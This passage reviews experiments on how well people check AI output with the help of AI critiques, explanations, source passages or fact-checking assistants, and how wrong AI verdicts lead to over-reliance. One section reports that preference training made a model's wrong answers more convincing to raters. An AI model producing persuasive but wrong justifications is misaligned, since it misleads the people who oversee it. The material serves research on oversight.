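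OpenAI's newer reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs, which made it more thorough and less prone to false alarms than a model that saw only the proposed change. Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate doesn't directly measure the comments' accuracy, because a programmer can follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. They report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but give no figure.

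### From code to factual prose

Some of CriticGPT's ability carried over to other kinds of text. McAleese and colleagues had it criticise ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. Whenever it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% similarly poorly.

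The critic helped people find answers that deserved another look. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had complained about, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference does not measure how much a critique improves a person's judgment of the same answer. Some reviewers may also have marked down a sound answer because the critique persuaded them. In the other 76% of cases, the complaint did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

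Critiques of code are easier to check than critiques of factual prose because a reader can run the code. A programmer can test a claim that a program fails on an empty list by giving it one. To check a claim that a biography has the wrong birth year, the reader has to find a source and decide whether to trust it. Summaries fall between the two, since the reader can settle most complaints by consulting the original text, but finding the relevant passage takes time. In the formula above, *V* is usually larger for prose, so a critic of prose should need to be more certain before it raises a complaint of the same importance.

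McAleese and colleagues also ran a test in which contractors could not run the code. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from two attempts at a difficult programming problem, with or without critiques of both. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The ban on running code may not explain this result, because the test used an early version of the critic without the search, and the problems were hard enough that it often missed the bugs. But unlike the preference ratings, the test directly measured whether people reached the right judgment.

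### Later tests with human readers

Much of the research on critics since 2025 has evaluated them automatically. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that existing critics of mathematical solutions often repeat the reasoning they should check. They therefore trained a small model on about 4,500 long critiques that check each step in a second way or question an initial critique, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. It scored an average of 67.1 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step, compared with 34.1 for the model they started from and 58.2 for GPT-4o.

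Yang and colleagues also used the critiques to help another model revise its answers to 500 mathematics problems. After critiques from the untrained critic, the other model corrected 0.8% of its answers but changed 2.6% from right to wrong. With DeepCritic, it corrected 4.6% and changed 1.4% from right to wrong. Mistaken criticism can evidently do more harm than good, but the study had no human readers, who might be harder or easier to mislead than that model.

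Other projects deal with invented criticism in a similar way. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs, has a second check on whether the problems it reports are real. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can recognise plausible but technically wrong code reviews. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), people compared critiques, but their task was to say which one they preferred and why.

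Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether critiques help people reach correct answers. They gave 32 graduates difficult multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams in mathematics and English. Participants answered some questions alone, some after seeing two answers by an AI model, and some after also seeing two AI critiques of those answers. The models were a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5.

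| Examination and model | Alone | With AI answers | With AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. The percentages correspond to 64 questions per test, so adding critiques changed the number of correct answers by +2, +1, +5 and −2, and only the +5 is more than a small fluctuation. Participants' confidence on the mathematics questions also rose with the critiques, from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale with the smaller model and from 3.4 to 3.6 with the larger. Critiques written by people did better in a separate experiment with easier questions, raising accuracy on all five tests by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points. The results are weak evidence that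 AI critiques add much once a person has seen the answers, though Wen, Lou and colleagues regard the results as encouraging.

Critiques also affect where people look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 experienced developers to review short programs containing planted problems. The developers completed 72 reviews: some alone, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a review that identified every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-generated. Developers given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it reported and concentrated on the parts of the program it had commented on, whereas those working alone looked in more varied places. Those given GPT-4's review also found more minor problems than those working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones.

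Neither kind of review saved time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was correct. Tufano and colleagues did not find that developers overlooked serious problems more often with GPT-4's review than without it. But if a critic comments only on trivial matters, a reader who follows it may spend the available time on them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes in industry. Developers in that study acted on many automated comments but also received faulty and irrelevant ones, and the changes took longer on average to complete.

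*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial with prose, at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26. An AI system wrote one clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers, alongside the human reviews. The system could run code and search the web, and it checked its own draft for unsupported claims. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than human ones for spotting technical errors, by 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues (by 0.38) and were more likely to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22).

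Among the reviewers and senior committee members who responded about an AI review, 46.6% agreed that it had raised something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Biswas and colleagues measured opinions, so the survey cannot show whether those changes were improvements or whether the other respondents were right to keep their view. Those respondents may have already known about the flaws, considered them unimportant, or ignored a valid criticism.

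*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides a more direct measurement. People checked whether court filings met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 88%. The problems they reported were more often real, and there was no evidence that they missed more real problems. In one category of major errors, correct rejections rose by 33 points. Any increase in the reviewers' confidence was small and not statistically significant, unlike the large rise that Shaw and Nave found among people using a chatbot that was often wrong. The average gain does not show what reviewers did when this assistant was wrong, but they could compare its advice with the documents it cited.

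## AI explanations compared with source passages

A reader who doubts a claim can read the relevant documents or ask an AI to read them and explain whether the claim is true. An explanation is much shorter than the documents, but the reader depends on the AI to find the right facts and draw the right conclusion from them. As a compromise, a search program can pick out a few passages and leave the conclusion to the reader. Two experiments, published in 2023 and 2026, gave some people explanations and others source text, and compared how well the two groups judged claims.

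### Help with deliberately difficult claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people recruited online to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. The researchers drew 200 of them, half true and half false, and used only claims that take at least two sentences of Wikipedia to settle. Each participant judged 20 claims, with instructions not to look them up. There were five groups of 16 people, who saw:

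- the claim alone;
- the claim and the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, with an average length of 188 words;
- the claim and a short explanation by ChatGPT, which included its verdict;
- the claim and two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false;
- the claim, the ten paragraphs and the explanation with its verdict.

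ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. It wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs that people read, so it had no better evidence than they did. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims with the paragraphs and 59.5% without them.

One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's explanation identified the spacecraft as Voyager 2 and gave the date of its flyby and the number of known moons, 14. The top-ranked paragraph described how close the spacecraft came to the planet's atmosphere and what it found about the magnetic field. Readers given paragraphs like this had to piece together the evidence for both halves of the claim, and the explanation saved them nearly all of that work.

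People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly, compared with 73% for people who also saw source passages and 74% for those who saw explanations. Both kinds of help clearly improved accuracy, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. But people with passages averaged 2.53 minutes per claim, while people with explanations averaged 1.01. On these averages alone, explanations would be the better choice, because readers reached about the same accuracy in 40% of the time.

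### Claims that the assistant got wrong

Si and colleagues then separated the claims that ChatGPT's single explanation got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how accurate each group was on both sets, including the groups that never saw that explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
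| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than chance and worse than people who saw nothing. They followed the wrong verdict about two times in three. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they do not seem to have become suspicious. Many commented that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

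The passage readers' accuracy also fell, from 79% to 54%, although they had no wrong verdict to follow. Even people without help did worse on these claims, which suggests that the claims were harder. The search program also contributed, because it did not find all the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and both ChatGPT and the passage readers were less accurate on those. Comparing 35% with 54% is therefore a better measure of the harm done by a wrong explanation than comparing 35% with 87%.

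People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7% of such cases). One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can see that the verdict doesn't follow without checking another source. The models of late 2026 probably contradict themselves much less often, so readers who have only an explanation would have fewer chances to catch an error.

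People also sometimes relied too little on correct explanations. In 46.4% of the cases where they rejected one, they went by a guess or by what they thought they knew. One participant who had toured Alcatraz wrongly remembered that well-behaved prisoners could earn time in a music room.

Passages did not make people more aware of their mistakes. On average, people with passages were more confident in their wrong judgments than people with explanations alone. Average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 with every kind of help.

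### Arguments for both sides, and explanations with passages

Showing people arguments for both sides, much like a very short debate, removed most of the over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that the single explanation got wrong. It fell from 87% to 73% on the other claims, because people had to decide which argument was better instead of adopting a verdict.

The better argument was easy to identify when the other was absurd. Asked to argue that the Neptune claim was false, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been there, and treated 14 known moons as contradicting "more than 13". The choice was much harder when ChatGPT invented a fact. One false claim said that baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins rank third in major league history. ChatGPT repeated that rank when arguing for the claim and gave his true rank, fifth,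 when arguing against it. It attributed both ranks to Wikipedia, so the reader could not tell from the text which one Wikipedia gives.

The experiment gives no good evidence that showing people both the explanation and the passages works better than showing them the passages alone. People given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages and lost the time that the explanation would have saved. When the explanation was wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 35% for people given only the explanation and 54% for people given only the passages. This is some reason to suspect that a wrong verdict still sways people who have the evidence in front of them, but each group had 16 people, and none of the differences between the combined help and either kind alone was statistically significant.

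### How accurate an assistant must be

If *p* is the share of claims that the assistant explains correctly, the figures in the table give these average accuracies:

- with explanations: 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)
- with passages: 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

Compared with passages, explanations raise readers' accuracy by 8 percentage points when they are right and lower it by 19 when they are wrong. If *p* is the share of explanations that are right, the two kinds of help lead to equal overall accuracy when 0.27*p* = 0.19, so explanations must be right at least about 70% of the time to match passages. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, only a little above this threshold, which is why the two groups had almost the same overall accuracy.

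The formula predicts that with a more accurate assistant, readers would do better with explanations than with passages. If 95% of the assistant's explanations were right, readers would average 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Explanations would also save them time. But a person who accepted every verdict without reading further would score 95%. In the experiment, too, people with explanations were right less often (74%) than ChatGPT was on its own (78%). As the assistant improves, readers with explanations do better mainly because they follow it, and they miss most of the errors it still makes.

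Suppose that misjudging a claim does five times as much harm when the assistant is wrong about it, because no one else will catch the mistake. Explanations must then be right about 92% of the time to work better than source passages. If the harm is ten times as great, they must be right about 96% of the time.

These thresholds depend on the four accuracies in the formula staying the same as *p* changes. The accuracies are also uncertain, because each comes from only 16 people. The break-even point would be 83% if the true gain from a correct explanation were 4 points instead of 8, and 61% if it were 12.

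Some evidence suggests that the 35% would fall with a better assistant. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well raters can tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. They sorted the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. They then averaged the raters' accuracy across the groups, giving each equal weight regardless of how often the model was right.

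Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed a small model through its training. Raters found it harder to spot the model's errors in school arithmetic after a stage that trained it on preferences between answers. When raters saw justifications for wrong answers that had fooled them without one, they caught 71.7% of the errors before this stage and 60.2% after it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also found that training for approval makes errors more convincing.

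The raters in these comparisons were AI models. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics answers and found moderate agreement. Justifications did not improve the students' accuracy, which was 83.6% without them and 80.9% with them. A sample of 19 students is too small to show how much harder it is for people to spot a stronger model's errors.

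If readers missed all of the assistant's errors, so that the 35% became zero, the break-even point under the formula would rise from 70% to 87%. An assistant that was right more often than that would still give readers a better average than passages, as long as the other three figures held. They may not, because a better search program would find more of the evidence and could raise the 79% that people achieved with passages. If passages also brought readers to 87% on the claims the assistant got right, explanations would never give the higher average, and their only advantage would be speed. The claims that a better assistant still got wrong would also tend to be harder, and passages might help people less with them.

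### Checking answers taken from a document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied a task closer to office work. Researchers and law firms use language models to fill in tables from large sets of documents, and someone then has to check the entries. In the study, 162 members of the public checked 15 such entries about three news articles on threatened animals. The entries gave the location of each study described, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

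The model had extracted all 15 answers correctly, so the researchers had it write a plausible wrong version of each. On average, 30% of the answers that people saw were wrong. One article was about the capercaillie, a large grouse that lives in Scotland. It reported that giving predators other food cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. In the wrong answer, breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

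A third of the participants could open and search the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer by a standard keyword formula. The rest saw an explanation written by a language model with access to the article, and read in the instructions that "a different AI" would check the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
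| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong answers they accepted. Since 70% of the answers were right,

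answers accepted = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

correct judgments = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.6*w* − 0.3, so

*w* = (answers accepted − correct judgments + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.60. The results are approximate because 30% was an average and the researchers excluded some responses. They are consistent with the direct comparison by Irons and colleagues, who found that people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups.

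The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People with explanations accepted three times as many wrong answers as people with passages, but they also accepted nearly every right answer, and right answers were more common. People with passages rejected more of the right answers, about 16%. By the same method as before, explanations would give higher average accuracy than passages if more than about 74% of the answers in the table were right, and higher than the full article if more than about 82% were. The 74% threshold is close to the 70% from the earlier experiment, even though the task and model were different.

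People with explanations were no less confident in their judgments than the others. They trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passage group, even though all three groups had checked answers with the same share of errors. The groups hardly differed in their trust in the supporting information itself. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers concluded that the AI was accurate, and that this trust may have made them less critical.

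The participants had no stake in the quality of the table. Professional checkers know the material and are responsible for the result, so they might accept fewer wrong answers.

### An explainer told to justify the answer

The 60% is open to an obvious objection, because the researchers instructed the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate" whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants believed they were reading an independent check. The model sometimes explained that an answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations.

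A model asked to check the answers would probably have rejected many of the planted errors, as the same model had extracted the correct answers from the same articles. The difference could be large. Suppose that a fair checker spotted nine in ten wrong answers, and that people treated its explanations as they treated ChatGPT's in the experiment by Si and colleagues, misjudging 13% of cases when the explanation was right and 65% when it was wrong. They would then accept

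0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 65% ≈ 18%

of the wrong answers, about the same as the CSIRO participants did with passages. So the 60% is a poor estimate for a tool that honestly checks an answer. It is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot why its own answer is right.

The objection is weaker against the finding that people follow wrong explanations. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT neutrally whether the claim was true according to the evidence, and when its verdict was wrong, people still adopted it about 65% of the time.

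In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, together with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and other groups of 25 also saw different kinds of explanation. People who saw only the answers accepted 54% of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones. These figures were 58% and 74% with an explanation written to argue for the answer, and 54% and 75% with the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering.

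The reasoning trace was not written to defend a finished answer, yet people accepted about as many answers with it as with the one-sided explanation. Each of these percentages is based on about 100 judgments, so a four-point difference in the wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. People accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 47%, when the explanation gave arguments for and against, but this result calls for the same caution. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that most participants could not solve, so participants had little basis for judging the answers, and they accepted more than half of the wrong ones even without an explanation.

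Participants judged poorly which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning traces 56.5% of the time, but accepted slightly more wrong answers with the one-sided explanations.

### Automating the search or the decision

Irons and colleagues explain their results using a distinction from general research on automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When someone checks a text, these correspond to finding the relevant passages, working out what they imply, judging the claim true or false, and correcting or deleting it.

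The tool that showed three paragraphs automated only the search. The model that wrote explanations also interpreted the article and recommended a decision. According to Irons and colleagues, earlier studies found that automating the search for information often improves people's performance, while automating decisions makes them less likely to notice when the machine fails. People who no longer make the decision themselves pay less attention to the task and know less about the details, so mistakes are harder for them to spot.

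The over-reliance in the CSIRO experiment may have come from the recommended decision or from the missing article, because people who were given explanations couldn't read the article. The earlier experiment helps separate these causes. People who saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, without a single verdict or the passages, did about as well on the difficult claims (56%) as people who read the passages (54%). People who had the passages and a wrong verdict scored 43%. The groups were small, so these differences are only suggestive, but they point to the verdict as the larger cause. One remedy would be to show readers the evidence without a verdict, which Google DeepMind has tried with paid raters.

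However, a reader who sees only the three paragraphs a program picked from an article can't tell whether it left out the one that matters. In the CSIRO experiment, the program searched for text resembling the answer, even when the answer was wrong. Readers can also misread good evidence. In the earlier experiment, some people had both passages and a correct explanation but still judged wrongly. They had misinterpreted the passages in 38.1% of these cases, and the passages were insufficient in 28.6%.

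An AI's verdict may do less harm if the evidence is short and easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could open in the same window. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, and the rest saw no explanation. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. People used 39% of the wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the certainty and 36% with no explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, so explanations did not noticeably increase over-reliance in this study.

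These percentages are lower than in the earlier experiment, where people given both passages and an explanation followed 57% of wrong verdicts, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Warren and colleagues gave people two documents to read instead of ten paragraphs, and their explanations pointed to specific parts of those documents. Choosing to do more research is also easier than declaring a claim false. Everyone in their study had the evidence, so the study does not show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without it.

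Participants were less likely to open all the evidence when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% did, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. In a pilot study, the researchers had asked only whether each claim was true. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to get participants to pay attention to it. This suggests that some readers will check claims themselves if they have the documents at hand and enough time.

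Evidence also has to be in a form that the reader can use. Computer code can contain everything needed to check a result, but it is of little use to someone who can't read it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments on a chatbot's claims about data. People who could follow citations to the steps and results of the analysis rated wrong claims as less accurate than did people who saw the code or no explanation.

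### When three passages are too few

The full article took longest to use, but people were more accurate with it on some kinds of answer. Irons and colleagues compared short, single answers, such as the location of a study, with answers that summarised a finding or listed several things. For short answers, accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of help. For summaries and lists, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with three passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

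Explanations and passages led to opposite errors on these longer answers. People with explanations accepted more of the answers than people with the full article did, and people with passages accepted fewer. Perhaps people with passages rejected answers they could not fully confirm. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

A few passages may not be enough to check a summary against its source. The capercaillie article, for example, recommended feeding predators as part of an emergency plan for the bird. The wrong version of this entry added restrictions on hunting permits and a public education campaign. A reader can confirm the feeding recommendation from a single paragraph, but has to know that the additions appear nowhere in the article to reject them. Claims that a summary adds to its source are therefore harder to check from extracts than claims that contradict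 it.

Reading the original article took about 13 seconds longer per correct judgment than reading three paragraphs, which is little extra time for checking a summary. The articles were short and written for a general audience, and the extra time would be much longer for a long contract or a technical report. The experiment did not test documents of that length, or let people start with the three paragraphs and open the full text if they were still unsure.

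## Google DeepMind's tests of a fact-checking assistant

A company can measure how often its chatbot makes false statements by paying people to check a sample of sentences or by having another AI system check them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a combination in which an AI system checked every sentence and people decided only the cases where its confidence was low. The researchers also varied how much of the AI's work people saw, from search results alone to a full explanation with a verdict.

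The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters with training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. The participants in the experiments were paid recruits from the website Prolific and had only a short tutorial. They could search the web and saw the whole answer around each sentence. For example, checking the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" requires knowing that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

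### How the assistant rates a sentence

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers trained on fact-checks that people had written. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for text that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects the most useful quotations, and a program confirms that each one appears word for word in the search results.
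4. It explains what the quotations imply about each claim and gives a verdict on it.
5. It rates the whole sentence accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

In one example, the assistant found two claims in a sentence about strawberries: that they contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily needs. It quoted one source giving adults' daily needs as 40 mg and another giving the vitamin C content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g, and it rated the sentence accurate.

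The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that broke the format rules, which left an average of 33. The most common rating among these became the AI's final rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became its confidence. For instance, if 24 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the AI's rating would be "accurate" with 73% confidence. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning the assistant was right about as often as they implied, even though they measure consistency and a model can make the same mistake in every run.

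### Leaving the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues call their method confidence-based hybridization. It uses the AI's rating when the AI's confidence is above 0.62, and the majority rating of several people otherwise.

On its own, the AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. In a first wave of the experiment, 475 people rated the same sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority rating was right for 80.6% of sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority rating was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. These sentences make up 14.6% of the set, so using people's ratings for them gives an overall accuracy of

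87.7% + 14.6% × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%.

That is about 30 more correct ratings among 1,918 sentences. The AI made roughly 236 mistakes, about 111 on the doubtful sentences and 125 on the others. People cannot correct those 125 because the AI's rating stands whenever it is confident. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

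The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. But the gain doesn't depend on that exact number, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

### Why people and AI seldom do better together

The hybrid's 89.3% is an example of complementarity, since it is higher than either the AI or people achieved alone. This is uncommon. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. On this scale, people with AI did better than people alone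 by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (an effect size of 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

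Hybridization takes advantage of this pattern. The AI was more accurate than people over the whole set, but its confidence score identified a subset on which people were more accurate. On that subset, the AI's help might make people more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the minority of experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Results were better where people and the AI did different parts of the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the earlier review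 had found no significant effect. But people can make such gains by following an AI that is better at the task than they are.

### Ten groups with different amounts of help

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether the assistant could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate than people on those sentences. They divided participants into ten separate groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table gives each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences if the researchers report it or if it can be calculated from their other figures. For the remaining groups, it shows whether they did significantly better or worse than the group without help.

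| What people saw | Sentences the AI rated correctly | Sentences the AI rated wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear difference) |
| Search results, evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear difference |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | Better | No clear difference |
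| Overall verdict | Better | No clear difference |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (better) | About 45%, calculated (worse) |
| The same, with confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised average accuracy, to 73.3%, about six percentage points above the group without help. This gain is based on the 67.3% accuracy given for that group in the paper's statistical appendix. A chart caption gives 69.3% instead, but the appendix figure agrees with the results in the table (60.5% × 71.3% + 39.5% × 61.5% ≈ 67.4%).

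Several kinds of help improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without significantly reducing it when the AI was wrong. Of these, only quoted evidence kept people from scoring lower than the unaided group when the AI was wrong, though the drops with the others could be due to chance. Reasoning with verdicts led to the highest accuracy when the AI was right, but people over-relied on the AI and did much worse than the unaided group when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving an average accuracy of 69.8%.

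The researchers had told all the assisted groups to be critical of the assistant, and a warning above its output said that the information could be misleading. These warnings did not prevent over-reliance, and neither did a bonus in a further test, which doubled people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided people's accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people with the same bonus.

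The quotations may have been useful even when the AI's rating was wrong, because the assistant can find the right passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person who sees only the passage may draw the right one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues and reports that participants often used source documents to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

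Selecting the quotations also seems to have mattered, because people who saw only the search results did no better than people without help. They also took the longest over each sentence. The assistant improved accuracy, but every kind of help slowed people down, and showing evidence was among the slowest.

The harm from reasoning with verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The harm was large (*p* < 0.001) and recurred in the test with a bonus. The overall gain from evidence had a *p* value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons between a kind of help and no help. If none of the nine kinds had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still show a difference that large about 19% of the time. When both groups could earn a bonus, people with evidence scored 72.4% and people without it 68.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

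The results also don't show that a verdict is harmless when it appears without reasoning or confidence. In the statistical model, a verdict with a confidence score had a statistically significant harmful effect, estimated at −0.356, while a condition listed as "no clear difference" had an estimate of −0.343. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could not distinguish between effects this similar.

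### Why the best help depends on who gets which sentences

The figures in the table show why evidence suited these sentences in particular. If *p* is the share of sentences that the AI rates correctly, people's average accuracy is

- with evidence: 0.793*p* + 0.64(1 − *p*)
- with evidence, reasoning and verdicts: 0.86*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*).

The two are equal when *p* is about 74%, and below that people do better with evidence alone. This break-even point is close to those of 70% and 74% in the earlier comparisons of explanations with passages, although the tasks and models were different. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that hybridization left to people, well below the break-even point, because the method gives people the sentences on which the AI is least reliable.

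The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, so assistants that give verdicts might do better in a test on the whole set. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller kinds of help worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI's own ratings were even more accurate on those sentences, so asking people did not improve accuracy. A company that chose the assistant with the best average on the whole set could therefore choose the wrong one for the sentences that people rate.

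### The 91.3% result and the effect of practice

The ten groups were too small to give each sentence enough ratings for a majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with 264 people. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and their majority rating was right on 84.5%. Using these ratings for the doubtful sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the paper. With ratings from people who had no help, the figure was 89.3%.

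This comparison does not isolate the effect of evidence, because some of the people who saw evidence had more practice. The ratings without help came from the first wave, while the later test was open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the result. A fair comparison would have needed a group from the same pool working without help at the same time, as in the test with ten groups.

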